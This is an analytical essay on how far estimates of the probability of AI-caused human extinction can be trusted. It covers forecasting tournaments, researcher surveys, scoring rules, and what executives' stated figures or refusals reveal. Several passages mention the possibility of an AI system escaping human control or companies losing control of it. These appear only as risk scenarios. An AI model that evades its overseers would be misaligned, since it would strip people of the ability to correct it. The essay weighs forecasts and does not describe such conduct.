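Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, nobody would believe them without seeing their evidence. A probability of AI extinction needs evidence just as much, but people forget to ask for it because most of the probabilities they come across rest on some tested method. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, deriving the number from a model, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

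Insurers rely on past cases, and statisticians call the set of cases used for an estimate a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, and the choice matters more for unusual events. For car accidents, it might change the estimate by about 20%. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether companies will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

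Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the risk, meaning sets of comparable past cases, on the view that they may be the best starting point for a forecast even when the event is in a real sense unprecedented. But the starting points can differ widely depending on the comparison chosen, and the past cases can't show which comparison is right. A forecaster who classes AI with earlier technologies starts from a record of no human extinctions, while one who classes it with the arrival of a more capable species starts from a long list of animals that humans wiped out.

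A model can sometimes make up for the lack of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization. Nobody has seen one, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. Together these give a defensible probability, because asteroids are a purely physical system. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how governments and companies respond to it. People have estimated how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as the brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether anyone will lose control of the AI.

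A reader's comment under the essay adds another difference. An astronomer can ask how likely an impact is if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making a product people will buy.

Models of AI catastrophe do exist, and one of them shows how much can depend on the way a forecaster sums up her uncertainty. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry to a prize contest on AI forecasts, calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He warns that averages mislead when the probabilities in a chain of steps are uncertain by orders of magnitude. To take an invented example, suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and a forecaster thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The average for each step is 50%, so the average for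 all three is 12.5%. But there are eight equally likely combinations:

- in one of them, all three steps have a probability of 90%, and the risk is 72.9%;
- in three, two steps do, and the risk is 8.1%;
- in three, only one does, and the risk is 0.9%;
- in the last, none does, and the risk is 0.1%.

An executive could honestly report a 12.5% risk of catastrophe while thinking there is a seven-in-eight chance that a better-informed forecaster would put it at 8.1% or less. Two executives with this same belief might publish quite different figures if one reported the average of the estimates they consider possible and the other reported something nearer the median.

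Without past cases or a trusted model, a forecaster has only her judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting figures "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think good judgment is still reasoning from past cases or from a model, even if the forecaster can't spell it out. If she asks people to trust her judgment without explaining it, they need some other reason to trust her, and the obvious one is that her earlier forecasts came true.

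### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasting competitions often use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score less. Suppose forecaster A gives some disaster a 1% chance, forecaster B gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. A loses about 0.01 points and B loses almost nothing. A forecaster who gave 60% rather than 70% to an ordinary event that did happen loses an extra 0.15 points, about fifteen times as much. A could therefore exaggerate every rare danger ten-thousandfold and still outscore B by being slightly better on ordinary questions.

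Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does the same except that she never goes below 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster, but their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and the expected difference in score on that event is tiny. A judge would need roughly a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F would outscore G, or about a trillion with the Brier score, which squares the distance between forecast and outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

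Comparing forecasters takes fewer events than this example suggests. F and G forecast different sets of events, so luck affects the gap between their scores more than skill does. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand events would be enough under the logarithmic score. A judge could also look only at the rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers and none of them happens, the judge has good reason to suspect her of exaggerating, because her estimates implied only about a 5% chance of that. But nobody has 300 dangers similar enough to AI extinction for the result to apply to it, so the lack of a reference class is the main obstacle here too.

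A forecast for 2100 also takes a lifetime to check. Researchers have tried to get around this delay with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. Where there is little evidence to find, forecasters' best strategy may be to start from an already published median.

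They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They acknowledge in a footnote that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave these aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify the numbers behind the restriction. That may be a fair rule for governments, but it doesn't help judge whether Amodei's 25% or Altman's "very low" is likely to be wrong, since either could be too high or too low.

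### How far the essay goes

In the new preface on Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor write that putting numbers on forecasts is usually good, and that Narayanan advises a large forecasting panel on AI. They don't accuse people who publish such estimates of trying to mislead anyone. They object to governments using the numbers to justify burdensome rules, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, because a state should not restrict people's freedom based on guesses that reasonable people can reject. They say that extinction forecasts may even be useful to companies and other private decision-makers.

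They want each forecast to come with a clear account of its method and evidence, so that officials can decide whether it is good enough. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, so their essay gives little support to an executive who cites the weakness of these estimates as his reason for saying nothing. If he followed their advice, he would publish his estimate along with the method and evidence behind it.

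Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and that governments should prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their original essay objected that the uncertainty applies to their position too, asking how they could know that restrictions would increase the risk, and why governments shouldn't also want policies that would help if the risk is high. This is a good objection, because a claim that some policy makes extinction more likely is itself a forecast about extinction, and it has no more of a reference class than a p(doom) estimate does.

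Defenders of extinction forecasts add that numbers help people see where they disagree and say what would change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million might agree that a devastating cyberattack by an AI system would be a bad sign. If the first person expected such attacks and the second had almost ruled them out, an attack should move the second person's estimate much further. The defenders also think short-range questions can show who understands AI better, since someone who is surprised by every advance probably has a poor idea of where AI is heading. A forecasting tournament that began before ChatGPT came out has since tested that idea.

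### A tournament with money for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, counts 169 participants: 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on questions about the near future. The tournament had four stages of forecasting and discussion, and rewarded participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

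The AI experts' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider this the best exercise of its kind, calculate that the AI experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. Both groups answered the same question about the same outcome and date, so differing definitions don't explain the gap. The participants had also spent months arguing with one another, and the institute reported that few changed their minds.

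The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study that brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the study traced many of the disagreements to differences in general outlook that go well beyond AI. The estimates may therefore depend a good deal on what people believed before they thought about AI.

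The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes from this kind of spread that the predictions carry little information about the world. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her as writing that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". She compares, for example, the superforecasters' 0.38% with the 30.5% given by a group of nine forecasters. But the nine were estimating the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, which is a broader outcome with a century longer to happen, so some of that gap would remain even if everybody agreed about AI. She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. That is hard to reconcile with cluelessness, since somebody who knew nothing would have no grounds for preferring 0.38% to 30.5%.

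### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more severely. During the tournament, participants had given probabilities for various levels of AI performance on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and for the year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students.

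| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on the reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology, for instance about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. As individuals, though, they were less accurate than two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

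In this tournament the experts did no worse than the superforecasters overall, and they did better on AI. This weakens a side point by Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that anyone who trusts these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' because research shows that experts forecast worse.

The scoring does support their main point, though. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the short-range questions with their estimates of the long-range risks and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. This doesn't prove that short-range skill is irrelevant. There were only 38 questions, many unrelated to AI, and the participants were all fairly good forecasters, which makes a correlation harder to find. More of the questions can be scored in 2030, but for now nobody can use these records to decide between 0.38% and 3%.

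### What AI researchers answer, and to which question

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which asked each participant one of three versions of a question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another asked for the probability that people's inability to control AI causes that outcome, and the third for the probability that AI advances cause it within 100 years. The share of participants who answered more than 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the version.

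AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats this as reassuring. It counts a further question about "extremely bad" outcomes as a fourth version, and notes that the median answer was 5% for three of the versions and 10% for the other. A wording effect of that size matters little for judging whether researchers take the danger seriously, but a lot for comparing one person's 5% with another's 10%.

Wording had a much larger effect when the project asked about dates. In its next survey, from December 2024, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The even-odds date for when all occupations could be automated was 2098. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, says that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If people can be this inconsistent about two descriptions of nearly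 the same event, their estimates of extinction probably depend on phrasing in ways nobody has tested.

The figures now in circulation come from that survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose to 10%, from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was about 18%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of these researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Portfolio similarly reports that 26% of respondents put it at 25% or more. Hanania takes this spread to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

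The sample also has weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (about 10%), and used 1,580 of them. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer, though nobody can tell from the replies alone. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the project found its names. Those who answered may also know less about the subject than their titles suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports from another survey that many AI experts, though skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

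Average estimates depend partly on who is asked. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience a version of the extinction question put to researchers in 2023. The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the kind of people who attend such events, and partly to changes in the question and two years of progress in AI.

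### Smaller disasters that can be scored

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every few months through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Narayanan advises. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers, collected in May and June, on the chance that AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert puts the risk at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%.

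The panel's estimates of catastrophe are no easier to check than others. But the panel also forecasts an event that people are much more likely to live to see, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gives this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Some of the panel's forecasts can be checked within months. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the groups estimate how long a software task AI systems will be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and all the medians are between three and four hours.

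Even answers to careful questions can be easy to misstate. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked participants what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid-progress scenario best described events. Someone who expected about a quarter of the panel to say so whatever happened would also answer 23%. Readers noticed the discrepancy, and the institute corrected its wording.

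Loose definitions of catastrophe also make estimates hard to compare. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030. A catastrophe in that study could be a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or serious harm to something intangible such as democratic norms. The panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% even if progress is rapid, but the panel defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths.

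Tetlock is also part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems make the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes such a forecaster as an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Tim Harford, a columnist for the Financial Times, writes that the project covers disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of humanity. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI causing the largest of these at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

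People can observe smaller losses from AI and might use them to estimate the risk of larger ones, roughly as astronomers did for asteroids. If AI accidents that kill dozens turned out to be ten times as common as forecasters expected, their estimates for accidents that kill a thousand would look too low as well. It is unclear how large a catastrophe this method can cover. A large asteroid does what a small one does with more energy, but an AI system that escaped human control might cause a catastrophe quite unlike the earlier losses from faults in power grids and hospital software. The low estimates produced by AI models also shouldn't count as an independent check on the human ones, because a model can read the published medians and stay close to them.

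### Thinking it through in public

Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their numbers, and found mostly the same speculation about superintelligent AI that anybody might engage in. Speculation can still be done well or badly, and Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medalist, tries to do it well in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). That year he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, rather than because he was especially worried.

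He sorts the arguments into layers, with the objections that come to mind at once at the bottom, the usual answers to them above, then the replies to those answers, and so on. He places his own earlier objections in the bottom layer. His main one in January 2025 was that an AI system would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks such objections make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes, but he says he is still far too uncertain to try to persuade anybody of a particular view.

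Gowers also admits that for some time he avoided thinking about the risk because he was afraid of what he would have to do if he came to believe in it. He says a 30% chance of extinction within five years isn't an extreme estimate in some circles, and wonders how he could face his small grandson if he believed it and didn't make a big effort to reduce the risk. This fear is a reason for underestimating the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave it out. It would presumably affect somebody whose company is building the technology more than it would a mathematician.

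His approach can improve an opinion, though it doesn't make the opinion measurable. Readers can see which objections he has considered and discount his conclusion if he has missed a good one, which they can't do when given only a figure of 10%.

### What an unreliable figure is still good for

Put side by side, the main estimates look like this.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
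| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% |

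Unlike measurements, these estimates have no known margin of error. The table therefore doesn't establish that the danger tripled between two surveys, or that 3% is nearer the truth than 10%.

The figures are still some evidence about the risk. People with very different training, some of whom had money at stake, have considered the question for months, and the typical answer in each group is well above one in a thousand. If there were a simple and convincing argument that the risk is one in a million, more of them would probably have found it and persuaded the others. This evidence is weak because they may share a bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the figures show only how much each group worries. But it is a reason to doubt anyone who calls the risk negligible without explaining what they have all missed.

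The second premise of the argument from uncertainty is that a personal estimate is arbitrary or unreliable. The evidence supports "unreliable" quite well, but unreliability alone doesn't establish the argument's conclusion. An unreliable estimate misleads people if the speaker presents it as a finding, but an executive who says "my guess is 10%, and informed people have guessed anything from nearly zero to far above that" has accurately described a poor estimate.

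He could claim more for his own figure if his record set him apart from these groups, but none of the exercises above scores the heads of AI companies separately. They do make predictions that people will be able to check roughly. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that industry leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, well before the median expert on the institute's panel does. If they are right, they will have beaten the experts on the pace of AI, which forecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated. Even that may be hard to establish, because people disagree about what counts as human-level. And a good record on the pace of AI would not show that an executive is better at judging whether AI will kill everyone, since the institute could not tell from accuracy on short-range questions whose long-range estimates to believe.

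## What an executive's number, or refusal, reveals about the speaker

Suppose a mountain guide tells her clients that a slope has a one-in-five chance of an avalanche, and then leads them onto it. Even if she is a poor judge of snow and they have learned little about the slope, they now know that she thinks it is dangerous and is taking them up anyway.

An executive's p(doom) can be good evidence about the executive even when it is weak evidence about AI. He decides what his company builds and how long it tests a system before releasing it. He will presumably decide differently if he puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% than if he puts it at 0.1%. So his estimate is useful to anyone who wants to predict or influence what he does, even if it is badly wrong.

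The estimate also makes his decisions easier to interpret. The decision to build doesn't reveal his probability of catastrophe, but once he states a probability *p*, an observer can infer a limit on how bad he thinks a catastrophe would be. Building is better on average than nobody building only if he counts a catastrophe as a loss less than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the gain from a good outcome. That limit is 99 times the gain if he says 1%, and three times if he says 25%.

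An executive who says 25% and keeps building therefore needs to explain why. He may count the loss as less than three times the gain, or he may expect his rivals to build the technology if he doesn't. The outcome to which Amodei gave 25% is too loosely defined for exact arithmetic, but a journalist could still ask him which reason is his. She would learn much less by asking an executive who says only that the chance is "not zero".

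### How far a statement should move a listener

How much a listener should learn from a statement depends on who else would have made it. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that people inside the AI companies hold alarming evidence that outsiders haven't seen. She thinks an insider who had such evidence would be 60% likely to say in public that the risk is "at least 10%", since some would keep quiet. She puts the likelihood at 20% for an insider who had no such evidence, since some people are gloomy anyway. If an insider then says it, she should raise her 30% to about 56%.

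Out of 1,000 situations like hers, 300 would involve alarming evidence, and the insider would speak in 180 of them. He would also speak in 140 of the other 700. Of the 320 situations in which he speaks, 180 involve alarming evidence, so his statement raises her probability that such evidence exists from 30% to about 56%.

A more cynical listener might think that half of the insiders without alarming evidence would say the same thing to make their product sound powerful. They would then speak in 350 of the 700 situations, and the statement would raise her probability only to 180 in 530, or about 34%. Her probability would stay the same only if insiders were equally likely to make the statement with or without the evidence. If those without it were more likely to make the statement, she should lower her probability and find Amodei's 25% reassuring. Few critics of the companies seem to go that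 far.

A listener can learn from a refusal too. If hearing a high figure would raise her probability, not hearing one has to lower it, at least a little.

| What the listener assumes | Would say "at least 10%" with alarming evidence | Would say it without | Her probability if the insider says it | Her probability if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders are fairly candid | 0.6 | 0.2 | 56% | 18% |
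| Many exaggerate for publicity | 0.6 | 0.5 | 34% | 26% |
| Lawyers silence half of those who would speak | 0.3 | 0.1 | 56% | 25% |
| Evidence makes no difference to what they say | 0.6 | 0.6 | 30% | 30% |

Exaggerating for publicity makes a high figure weaker evidence that the speaker is worried. If legal caution silences the same proportion of worried and unworried insiders, a high figure remains as strong evidence as before, but silence becomes less reassuring.

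These inferences are about what insiders know, which is only indirect evidence of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Suppose the first listener would put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if insiders had alarming evidence and at 5% if they didn't. The statement nearly doubles her confidence that insiders have such evidence, but it raises her overall estimate of catastrophe only from 8% to a little under 11%.

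### Selling the danger or playing it down

In June 2025 eWeek reported the suspicion that executives' visions of doom are "grim marketing", since a product seems more important if it might destroy the world. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes a similar point about extinction warnings. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He reads insiders' extinction warnings as claims that their own work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment, and he argues that the warnings distract people from the damage AI is already doing.

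The Straits Times opinion piece *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (April 2026) describes two cases of AI companies restricting access to their models. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous for general release, then released it, and little happened except that people became more curious about the company. In 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which could find unknown flaws in widely used software, to a few vetted companies and announced this with a slick video. The article also cites studies going back to the 1940s in which speakers persuaded educated or sceptical audiences better by admitting the weaknesses of their case.

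These cases show that a warning can be good publicity, but they don't show that the people who gave it were unworried. A cautious company that overestimated GPT-2 would have behaved the same way. The article itself calls Anthropic's evidence about Mythos unsettling.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) thinks the charge is clearly false. He points out that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as concerned. In the latest AI Impacts survey, which drew mostly on academics, 72% of respondents wanted safety research to be given higher priority. He also says the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

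The academics' worry shows that people can hold this view without making money from it, but a particular executive might still repeat it only because it is useful to them. The early statements are better evidence because they come from the executives themselves, but a cynic can point out that Altman's warnings helped OpenAI, which began as a safety-minded organisation, attract money and recruits.

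The leaders of the largest technology companies have mostly played down talk of doom, though they would be expected to use it if it sold AI. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI, though his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed that year's statement on extinction. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on, and has perhaps gained more from the boom than anyone. He compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023, and Direct Message News reported his more recent opinion in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'* (2026).

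These men may simply believe what they say. But they also have a reason to reassure people. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules. This counts against one popular version of the hype charge, that the companies want strict regulation in order to shut out smaller competitors. (Alexander notes that some company leaders now want the industry to coordinate on slowing down, which has revived the suspicion.)

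The founders' language softened as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think people were going to go extinct and that he expected "the best world ever". *The Intelligence Age*, an essay he published the following September, didn't mention extinction, and the only drawback it specified was disruption to jobs. A month later Amodei published a long essay on how good the world could become with AI. Both men may have changed their minds, or at least their emphasis, as they saw the technology develop. But by then they had also acquired investors, lawyers and the attention of regulators, and an outsider can't easily tell whether that explains the change instead.

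An outsider can, however, ask whether a statement harms the speaker's own interests. Hubinger's post, which gave odds above 10%, came weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* quotes him as writing that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, though he considered the immediate risk from current models low. His colleague Samuel Marks, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, said that present methods can only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Such remarks make it harder for Anthropic to sell itself as the careful company, though they might also make the technology sound powerful. The investor Bill Ackman called the episode "concerning".

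An executive risks much less by saying "very low" in the same circumstances, because investors would like to hear it. If insiders with alarming evidence would say it with a probability of 0.5, and those without with a probability of 0.7, then a listener who saw a 30% chance that the executive had such evidence should lower that only to about 23%. So a high figure from the head of a company that is seeking investment probably deserves more weight than a reassurance from the same person, unless listeners have good reason to think that fear attracts those investors.

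### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker can make it freely and it affects what he gets only through the listener's reaction. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines it as plain conversation that is unmediated, non-binding and irrelevant to anyone's payoff. Cheap talk can still be informative, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of how informative it can be.

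Suppose that, as far as the public knows, an executive's private estimate is equally likely to be any figure from 0% to 40%. The public wants its estimate to match his, but he wants it to be four percentage points lower because he fears heavy regulation. If people took his figures at face value, he would subtract four points. They would learn to add four back, so he would subtract more, and his exact figures would soon mean nothing.

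An executive could still be believed if he used only two vague words, though. Suppose he says "low" when his estimate is below 28% and "high" when it is above. People will take "low" to mean 14%, the middle of that range, and "high" to mean 34%. An executive at exactly 28% would like the public to believe 24%, which is halfway between the two, so either word suits him equally. Below 28% he does better by saying "low", and above it by saying "high", so he has no reason to lie, but "low" now covers estimates as high as 27%.

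The further the executive's wishes are from the public's, the fewer words he can credibly use to describe the risk. If he wanted to shift the public's estimate by only one percentage point, he could credibly use four words, one each for the ranges 0–16%, 16–28%, 28–36% and 36–40%. If he wanted to shift it by ten points or more, people would learn nothing from any word he chose and would ignore him.

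Sobel and Crawford proved under standard assumptions that when each side is responding as well as it can to the other, the better-informed side always in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth is in. With some further assumptions, they showed that talk can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, speakers can reveal everything if both sides have the same interests, but nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

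Altman's "very low" and Hassabis's "probably non-negligible" look like the broad categories in this theory. But an honest executive might choose the same phrases out of modesty. The theory also assumes that the public knows which way the speaker leans and how strongly. People who suspect executives of exaggerating the danger for publicity will adjust a figure downward, while those who suspect them of playing it down to reassure regulators will adjust it upward.

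Few executives can lie without consequences, either. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places lying without consequences at one end of a continuum. At the other end, people can withhold information but can't lie about it. An executive who says 1% on a podcast and 30% to his staff risks a staff member repeating the second figure. Coxon has already accused unnamed senior people at the laboratories of this kind of double speaking, without giving a figure. Aumann and Hart show that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has anything to reveal, so a patient interview may be more useful than a question in a corridor.

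Speakers also have more reason to mean what they say when listeners can sue them over it. A company that wants to sell securities in the United States must generally file a registration statement first. Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, had written in one that it believed its contracts were lawful. Pension funds that had bought its shares sued, citing federal lawsuits that accused it of taking kickbacks. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that anyone who states an opinion affirms one fact, that they actually hold it. An opinion can also imply something about its basis. "We believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead investors if the company had never consulted a lawyer, or if its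 own lawyers had advised the opposite, although the company needn't disclose every fact that points the other way. By analogy, an executive who calls the risk "very low" suggests that he has some grounds for saying so and isn't contradicting his own safety staff, whereas one who adds that he is only guessing suggests much less. The ruling concerns registration statements rather than podcast interviews, and how much an opinion implies depends on its context. But SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions* predicts that the ruling will affect other antifraud rules with similar wording, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to sell shares to the public.

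### Reading silence

Silence can reveal a great deal when the speaker could have proved what he knows. Suppose five manufacturers have audited failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and each can publish its rate or keep quiet. At first, buyers assume that any maker who doesn't publish has the average rate, 3%. The makers with rates of 1% and 2% look better if they publish, so they do. Buyers then realise that the silent makers have rates of 3%, 4% or 5%, which average 4%, so the 3% maker publishes too. The remaining two rates average 4.5%, so the 4% maker also publishes, and buyers can infer that the one silent maker has a rate of 5%.

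Economists call this unravelling, and they trace it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. It depends on the audit, and nobody can audit an executive's private estimate. An executive who privately puts catastrophe at 1% can't prove it, because one who puts it at 30% could also say 1%. Executives with low estimates therefore can't distinguish themselves by speaking, and listeners can't treat a refusal as a confession of a high estimate.

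It also isn't clear which answers an executive would want to hide. A high figure may alarm regulators, but a very low one may make him look complacent and upset employees who joined the company to work on safety. He might decline to answer whatever his estimate is, and then his refusal would show only that he has a policy of declining. Hassabis has declined in more than one interview and given much the same reason each time, which makes it less likely that he is hiding a recent change of mind.

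When the listener assumed insiders were candid, their silence lowered her probability from 30% to 18%, because people with alarming evidence were more likely to speak. In the manufacturers' case, silence is a bad sign because those with good news speak first. In AI, people at both extremes speak. Huang dismisses the danger, while Amodei and Musk have given figures of 20% or more. Executives who decline to give a number may therefore hold views somewhere in between, though these few examples are weak evidence for a pattern.

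Even when claims can be proved, people often read too little into silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information.

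That feedback is missing when an executive refuses to give his p(doom), because the public rarely finds out what he would have said. If people make this mistake with information that a sender could have proved, they may also fail to notice when a refusal does mean something. But some of what a company knows can be checked, such as its safety-test results, incident records and written warnings from its staff. If a company had always published a particular test result and then stopped without explanation, the manufacturers' logic would apply fairly well, and outsiders would have better grounds for suspicion than when a chief executive won't give a percentage.

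### Hinton's two figures

Even a sincere estimate may differ from the speaker's own impression of the risk. Hinton usually puts it at 10% to 20%, but in 2024 he said he actually thought it was above 50%. He didn't normally give the higher figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and 10% to 20% seemed plausible to him once he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

A listener who consults only Hinton should probably want the lower estimate, since it draws on many people's judgment. If she is collecting opinions from several experts, she needs their own impressions. Suppose three experts would say 60%, 20% and 10% if they ignored one another, which gives an average of 30%. If the first defers to the others and says 30% instead, the listener's average falls to 20% because she has counted the other two experts' opinions twice. If all three adjust in this way, she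 hears 30% from everyone and wrongly concludes that their own impressions agree.

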